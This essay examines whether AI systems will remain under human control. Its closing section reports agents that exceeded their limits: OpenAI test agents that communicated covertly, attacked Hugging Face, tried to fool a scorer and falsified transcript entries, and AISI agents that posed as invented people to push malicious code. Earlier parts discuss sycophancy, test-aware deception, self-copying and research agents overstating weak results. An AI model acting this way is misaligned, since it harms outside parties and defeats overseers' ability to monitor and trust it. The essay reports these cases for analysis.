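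Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to make AI systems the opposite of tame foxes. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them and developers copy what succeeds. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to whichever systems give them an edge over their rivals, and that these systems "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

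A system can be selfish in his sense without feeling greedy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, a system that helps engineers build smarter successors that are harder to understand is selfish, even though the engineers asked for its help.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. They point out that people killed or refused to breed dogs that bit them, and so produced meek and obedient animals. The result depends on who does the selecting. Blind selection favours the individuals best at securing their own survival and reproduction, whereas under domestication people control reproduction and can select for almost anything. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since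 developers decide which models to train, release and retire.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could select for lethal ones, just as some owners wanted vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without supervision. They call this "going feral".

Hendrycks could say that competition leaves the selectors little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines competed for passengers and flying became much safer. This shows that competition need not reward recklessness, but airlines had an unusually strong incentive to improve safety because their own customers risk dying in a crash. A firm that uses a ruthless trading agent may profit while other people bear the losses. Markets select for safety most reliably when the buyer bears the risk, and regulators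 have to push for it when the buyer doesn't.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI". Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, separates "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich separate domesticated systems from feral ones. But the three think domestic animals give false reassurance, because farmers selected for traits like fur colour and milk, which hardly affect whether a farmer can control an animal. Developers, they write, select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

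Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate must come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess computers are good evidence that high ability doesn't bring a wish to escape, but they are poor evidence about the means of escape, because playing better chess doesn't help a program get around a restriction. The abilities of an agent that writes software and operates computers would help it do so.

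Such an agent can also resist an interruption without an evolved drive, as the library's letters example showed. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside in their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls the argument for it weak. When he returned to the subject in *What Does AI Want?*, a reader objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If the reader is right that the agents were only pursuing a goal people had set, domestication in Boudry's sense did not prevent the break-in.

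Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that many models are free to download, so anyone can copy and alter them. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, and that dogs became so varied because thousands of people wanted different things from them. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but that doesn't protect the victims when someone deliberately breeds a system for fraud.

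The two sides largely agree about feral systems. If any attempt to eradicate self-copying programs misses a few, the survivors will be the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about how near the danger is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies, but acknowledges that this isn't yet evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and blind selection until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

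### A model that pleased its users too much

Even when people fully control selection, it can go wrong in a way unrelated to dominance. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it even endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

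OpenAI says that it trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers, and concedes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users were in effect helping to choose which behaviour continued, and they rewarded answers they liked at the time.

This can make a model worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users approve of 70 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and that flattery adds 15 percentage points to both. A plain model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets approval for 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 per cent of its answers. A flattering model that is right 80 per cent of the time gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 + 15 = 79 per cent. A developer who chooses the model with the higher approval rate will keep the flattering model, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

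Similarly, many buyers like the flat faces of pugs and bulldogs, so breeders made the faces flatter, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe. In both cases people got the trait they selected for, but it was not quite the one they needed. The flattering model was also so docile that it agreed with its users too readily. The same fault would make a guide dog dangerous, because it would obey a command to walk its owner into traffic.

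Both sides of the argument about domestication can use this case. OpenAI noticed the flattery and removed it, as Boudry would expect of a breeder. But it noticed only after the release, and flattery is fairly easy to see. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and later said that behavioural problems should block a launch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure, though people can stay satisfied for years with advice that harms them.

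### Where the comparison with animals fails

Foxes breed once a year, so Belyaev needed about ten years for ten generations. Developers can change a model in weeks. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research about Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper, AI could pass on traits it has acquired and improve itself by design. A sheepdog's puppies have to learn to herd for themselves, whereas a copy of a trained model has everything the original learned. Boudry and Friederich add that companies borrow one another's ideas, so an improvement in one line of models soon appears in others.

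Speed also helps the people in charge, since OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update almost at once, while a kennel club can't recall a breed. A company loses this advantage once it lets people download a model, because it can't withdraw their copies.

A larger difference is the breadth of what AI systems can do. A horse is much stronger than its owner, but a simple latch keeps most horses in their stables because they can't work out how to open it. People can control animals that are stronger or have a better sense of smell because people are far better at planning. Domestic animals are therefore good evidence that a servant can surpass its master at particular tasks. They provide almost no evidence about whether a master can keep control of a servant that also plans better, because nobody has ever bred such an animal.

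Boudry and Friederich think breadth may even help, since developers and regulators will test a general system in many ways and select against many faults. That seems right about the faults the testers think of. But a shepherd can watch a dog do nearly everything it will ever do at work, whereas no company can try every request its users will make.

Developers also have a limited view of what they are selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge a system by its behaviour and not by how it works inside. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes. Breeders did have failures, and Boudry and Friederich mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

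The method is much riskier when one system does a great deal of work. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a serious failure. Its developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That would be very good for a sheepdog, but if people use the model a million times a day, the result is compatible with nearly 1,000 serious failures daily.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the trials. A sheepdog doesn't know that its performance at a trial may decide whether it has puppies. An AI system that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation of how systems become selfish is circular, because a system would hide its motives only if it were already selfish. But a system might behave well in tests to serve some other goal that it could pursue only after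 release, and the developer would then be selecting for good behaviour during tests.

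## How AI systems compare with people, alone and with tools

Anyone comparing a machine with a person has to decide which tools the person may use. An accounting program easily beats an accountant who has only a pencil, but few accountants work that way. A fairer standard is a human with tools, meaning a person with their usual software and instruments.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a testable prediction about people with tools. They argue that people owe their power over the world to technology, not biology. Our bodies differ little from those of our distant ancestors, yet we can alter the planet's climate.

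Their prediction does not assume that machines exist to serve us. But if it is right, it supplies a reason, missing from the subordination argument, to think that machines will not surpass people at certain important tasks.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable and that machines already far outperform people at chess. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters little in most real-world mental work. They argue that in many areas people already do nearly as well as anyone could, because chance decides so much of the outcome, and they call the remaining error "irreducible".

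Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at predicting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have some simple software to help them. They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

Neither a tie nor a victory over untrained people would refute this claim. The word "meaningfully" is more open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear how much to allow for small, familiar human failings, such as a persuader's limited patience.

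*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats both halves of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as already false or about to become so. *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. That forecast could come true without quite refuting the original prediction, because it is about people working without AI assistance, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor allow people simple tools and think teams will do best.

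### Persuading strangers by text

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion on nearly 7,000 people. In most experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. They measured each persuader's effect against a comparison group that had chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The effects below are in percentage points.

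| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, later | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
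| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned bonuses based on how well they did relative to the AI systems. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

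The human participants had fewer tools than usual. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers. This may have mattered, because the AI systems seem to have won by being fast. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message in around a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters.

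The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, persuasion tended to rise with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that people's main disadvantage is speed, but speed matters more in text conversations than they expected. A campaign that wants votes will not care whether its AI argues better or just faster.

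In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had worked for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The gap was 14.7 pence, but an earlier version of the paper put it at 10.8, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), so it is less certain how far the AI led than that it did.

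None of this tests the prediction exactly as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and donating up to a pound to Save the Children is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an older experiment, in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A closer test would have persuaders recommend the worse of two savings accounts to people investing their own money, though it would be hard to run ethically.

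Their reason for the prediction is harder to defend than the prediction itself. They think trained people are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. If professional fundraisers were close to that limit, the AI could not have had three times their effect. A plausible reply is that canvassers are used to talking, not typing, and may do better on a doorstep. But this narrows the prediction, since a great deal of persuasion now happens in text.

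Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A single conversation with an AI system therefore changes opinions little in the long run, though nobody yet knows what regular conversations would do.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. A team of trained people usually makes such an advertisement, using any tools they want. But an advertisement can't answer questions, so part of the models' advantage may come from the format.

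### Forecasting and the limits of chance

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, given what everyone knows, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of

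0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 80 per cent can expect a score of 0.22. Nobody with the same information can expect to beat 0.21, however clever they are. Narayanan and Kapoor have this sort of limit in mind.

But the limit depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose that half of the events in this group really have a 90 per cent chance and half have a 50 per cent chance, and that a better-informed forecaster can tell them apart. Her expected error is 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, which averages 0.17, lower than forecasters without that information can expect to achieve.

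AI systems can gather more information than people have time to. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how its system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

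Forecasting results changed quickly during 2026. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still beat AI models, and projected that the models might overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's running test of AI systems against superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute could not distinguish the performance of several AI systems from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. It called this a tie, not a win, and warned that it was extrapolating from superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024.

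Some of the systems may have relied on people's forecasts. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, points out in *Not So Fast* that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies the price is as accurate as the market without having judged anything. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the chance that some of so many would do well by luck. The superforecasters' median had not clearly beaten it either, so this objection doesn't show that people are ahead.

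On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reports in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had predicted outcomes such as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction. AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

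This result is the most direct challenge to the forecasting half of the prediction, but it comes from only one contest, and a ranking does not show how big the margins were. The questions ran for about four months, and the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. They also competed as individuals, while Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on teams. But the entrants probably had better tools than the prediction allows them, since human forecasters already use AI for research. The result is more impressive for that reason, because an AI system working without a person finished ahead of people who were free to use AI.

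By the autumn, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised systems equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts consulted for the post still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments need conditional forecasts when they choose policies.

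Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes three rough estimates of how much better AI could get at forecasting, all by analogy, including one with how far chess programs have moved ahead of champions. If a good prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would, on these estimates, give it 54 to 62 per cent on average. Much of the arithmetic is guesswork, by the post's own account. If the estimates are about right, Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that chance leaves little room to improve on the best forecasts, and the argument is over whether a gain of 4 to 12 points is "meaningful". It would be to an investor who could bet on thousands of events, but perhaps not to a minister judging whether one ally will hold an early election.

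AI has caught up with trained individuals at ordinary forecasting, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms good teams. The forecasting half of the prediction still holds, though less securely than in 2025.

### Mathematics, puzzles and research

Success in mathematics is harder to attribute to luck. FrontierMath is a set of problems with answers that a computer can check, and its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When the research group Epoch AI launched that level in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 the news outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between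 the best systems. These scores do not directly compare the model with mathematicians, but very few people could solve even several of the problems, which come from widely separated fields.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 were made to be easy for people and hard for AI. They resemble small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

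The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, and by that score people are still well ahead. But the gap between the two scores shows that machines have tools as well. If a person's notebook counts as part of their ability, it is hard to see why a model's equivalent should not count too. A comparison has to specify which tools each side can use.

People do best against AI on tasks whose answers no one can write down beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further money for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work, acting as conference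 reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, and presented the weak results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, often for the same faults the authors later found, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They also fell short as servants, because they ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

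The people in this comparison had months, but the agents stopped with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for the model unspent, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the result. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and had their own answers to compare it with. Narayanan and Kapoor both co-wrote the paper and have a view to defend. Still, a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software around it, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

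Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten experts at narrower research tasks, such as training a small model faster, where a program can score each attempt. Ashby would have expected this, since a machine that can measure its progress can keep selecting better attempts. In the open-ended work, the agents lacked a sense of when a result was good enough. That could plausibly be the "judgement" that defenders of the subordination argument say machines lack, but the evidence covers only the models of mid-2026 and doesn't link the failure to the agents having been made to serve people.

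Developers' own demonstrations are harder to use as evidence, because it is often unclear how much people contributed. Google claimed in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google did not say what it counted as human help. They accept, however, that agents can now work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

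### Whether a person with AI beats AI alone

A person with an AI system can apparently never do worse than the system alone, because she can always accept its answer, and she can do better whenever she spots a mistake. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) uses this reasoning to recommend superforecasters plus AI over either alone.

The trouble is that she has to know when to disagree. Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and a person is right 70 per cent of the time. If the person overrides the machine in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, the pair is right in

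0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent of cases

The person has made the result worse. Now suppose she overrides it in the fifth of cases that the machine finds hardest, where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, and that she is still right in 70 per cent of them. The pair is then right 92 per cent of the time, although she is no better at the task than before. In general,

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (person's accuracy in those cases − machine's accuracy in those cases)

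Whether a person improves an AI system's results by stepping in depends on how well each does in those cases, not overall. The weaker partner can improve the stronger one's results, but only by doing better in some cases and recognizing which ones.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to make results worse when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's, but as AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person made results worse.

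Goh and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which gave written medical cases to 50 American doctors. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it, so the doctors who could use it gained little from a system that did better alone. They might have gained more with training or with a system that gave better explanations.

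Chess is the extreme case. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair then plays as well as the program, but the person only carries out its moves.

Other work still benefits from human involvement. The programmer Willison finds that AI helps him decide what software to build and helps him check it, but that his value depends on how deeply he understands the problem. The balance is shifting in forecasting, where the company FutureSearch employs a superforecaster. Its co-founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the man knows its systems will surpass him. Whether a person with AI beats AI alone therefore depends on the task, and can change within a year.

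A person can also be worth including for reasons other than accuracy. A hospital may want a doctor to approve each diagnosis so that someone is responsible for it. If the doctor's changes make the diagnoses slightly worse, patients' health suffers, and the hospital has to decide whether accountability justifies that harm or whether it can get accountability with less harm, for instance by having doctors check only a sample.

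### Human intelligence as a collective achievement

A different objection is that all these tests wrongly compare AI with individual people. An article from The Conversation in February 2026 calls this comparison "a category error" because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists rely on shared methods, on institutions and on a language that others built up over thousands of years, and groups can outperform their best members. The article describes claims that AI will surpass human intelligence as more hype than insight.

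The premise is largely true, and Hume's ship's carpenter illustrates it well. The premise is also a useful reminder that beating one person is not the same as beating a profession. Out-arguing any single debater does not show that a system could replace a parliament, and a system that beats a lone forecaster may lose to a good team.

But the conclusion depends on too high a standard for AI, that of surpassing humanity as a whole. No individual, company or university meets that standard, yet some people are plainly better than others at mathematics. A system that beat every person and team at every task anyone could set might still fall short of everything humanity has achieved together, but that would be little comfort to the people it had outperformed. Employers choose between a system and a person or a team, so those are the comparisons that affect people's work.

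The article also says that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That was doubtful in February and is wrong now, at least if cooperating means dividing up work and correcting one another, as it ordinarily does. Some of the best forecasting systems combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer, and a few dozen agents built Google's operating system. The models also learned from what people wrote, so they share some of the collective inheritance. The article rightly adds that this inheritance is lopsided, since about 80 per cent of online content is in ten languages. Models probably do worse in the others, and people can test this language by language.

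Calling the comparison a category error is also in tension with the article's claim, in the heading "Useful tools, not superior minds", that people remain ahead of AI. If AI and human intelligence can't be compared, neither can be ahead of the other.

### Counting every machine as human

Alongside their prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader claim that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which "AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". This resembles the view in *Erewhon* that machines are extra limbs, and it is true for a reason that makes it uninformative.

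Call an AI system's performance at some task *P*(AI), and call the best performance that people could achieve with its help *P*(people + AI). One way to use the system is to give it the whole task and hand in whatever it produces. So, for any system and any task,

*P*(people + AI) ≥ *P*(AI)

The inequality holds for a pocket calculator, and it would also hold for a machine that made every scientific discovery of the next century by itself. If every AI system counts as part of human ability, "AI cannot surpass humans" is true by definition, so no test could count against it and it can't be used to predict what a system will do when it acts alone.

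The difference between the two sides, *P*(people + AI) − *P*(AI), is more informative because it measures what people add. It is about zero in chess and, according to evidence from Kirgis and colleagues, still large in open-ended research. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, which are also informative because they limit people to simple tools and so could turn out false.

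Even the inequality holds only if people have access to the system and it does what they ask. Only then can they count its ability as theirs, just as Butler's coachman counted as a limb only while he obeyed. The claim that "AI cannot surpass humans", in this sense, therefore assumes that AI will stay under human control and can't be used as evidence for that.

The argument also adds all human abilities together, as if people were all on one side, which hides the fact that one person can use a tool against another. When an AI system persuades someone to donate to a charity, its skill adds to what the charity can do, but not to the donor's power to resist. A voter who argues with a campaign's chatbot is in the same position as the donor.

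Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that controlling AI will be much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. But an inspector who uses one AI system to check another, and can't judge the work herself, depends on the system that does the checking. Participants in the persuasion experiments had little idea which of their partners' claims were inaccurate, which suggests that she may not notice when that system's output is false.

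## Whether AI systems in use have stayed in service

The subordination argument has two premises, that machines will keep serving us and that people will discard any that stop. No engine of Butler's day could pursue a task by itself, so in 1872 people could only argue about these premises. By 2026 AI agents were working for days with little supervision, and some did things their operators had not authorised.

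In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described "loss of control" as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. People can lose one of these kinds of control and keep another. For instance, an agent might ignore a limit but stop as soon as someone cuts off its access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

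In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had gone wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

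Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The agents looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

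OpenAI had also accidentally given some agents a reason to cheat. According to Redwood Research's edition of the findings, the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the permitted way. Still, the instructions clearly allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and recognised that the attack lay outside their tasks, but they joined it anyway. At least one refused. A commenter in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes its reasoning, in which it calls the activity malicious.

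On one reading, the agents never stopped serving. OpenAI called their actions a by-product of attempts to solve the test. A reader of Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also doubts that "rogue agency" describes the attack correctly and suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. The attack would then be an instrumental goal, like the library agent's copy of the letters, and the agents' purposes would still be derived.

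This reading fits most of the evidence, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and Cotra describes agents helping one another when it did nothing for their own task. Nobody had given them the group's success as a goal. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain it. If so, the purpose came from people through training, but nobody intended this result. The Hindustan Times describes an odder case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist hidden malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

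The other reading is that the agents exceeded their authority, and it is compatible with the first. An employee who forges invoices to meet a sales target got the target from her manager, but the manager has still lost control of her. OpenAI's agents likewise had derived purposes, and they still went beyond their limits and intruded into Hugging Face's systems. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in is consistent with that intrusion.

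People could stop the agents once they knew about them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and some of them detected that they had lost access and waited. But OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, eight days after the attack began. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. As Wiener had warned, an off switch was no help until someone knew to use it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The investigators could not check this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that part of the incident.

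Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that later agents could secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and draw newer models into the scheme. Her estimate is hard to interpret because no one has a way to measure the distance to an event that has never happened. In a shorter post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and Cotra herself grants that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Her better point is that techniques for fooling a scorer also alter the records that people read. Agents had inserted false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

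### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents built on seven models search them for protected data. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and they contained the incident within about an hour of discovering the cause. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, some dating from 25 July.

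In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project that anyone can use. It posed as several invented people to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos (21 per cent) and 1 of the 35 runs with Sol (3 per cent). These percentages are less informative than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity.

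AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the agents did not escape from anything, as Scientific American also reports. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. OpenAI's agents broke a rule that was in their instructions, whereas AISI's broke one that everybody had taken for granted. People rely on unstated rules all the time. A manager who sends someone to collect a parcel doesn't add that he mustn't steal a van to do it. If an agent needs every such rule spelled out, its user has to foresee each bad method, which is harder when the agent is good at finding methods.

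According to AISI, the agents did this because they were trying to complete the task it had set. Mistakes in some of its prompts led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. But in other runs the agents had everything they needed to solve the problem properly and still went outside the task's limits, so the mistakes are only part of the cause.

### What test conditions leave uncertain

Both organisations wanted to measure the limits of what their models could do, so they removed safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in an office. AISI acknowledges that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought it was in an exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a person,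 although the volunteer received its messages either way.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, but that low share can be misleading because most of the others never found the message board. Over 90 per cent of the agents using the board at the height of the attack joined in.

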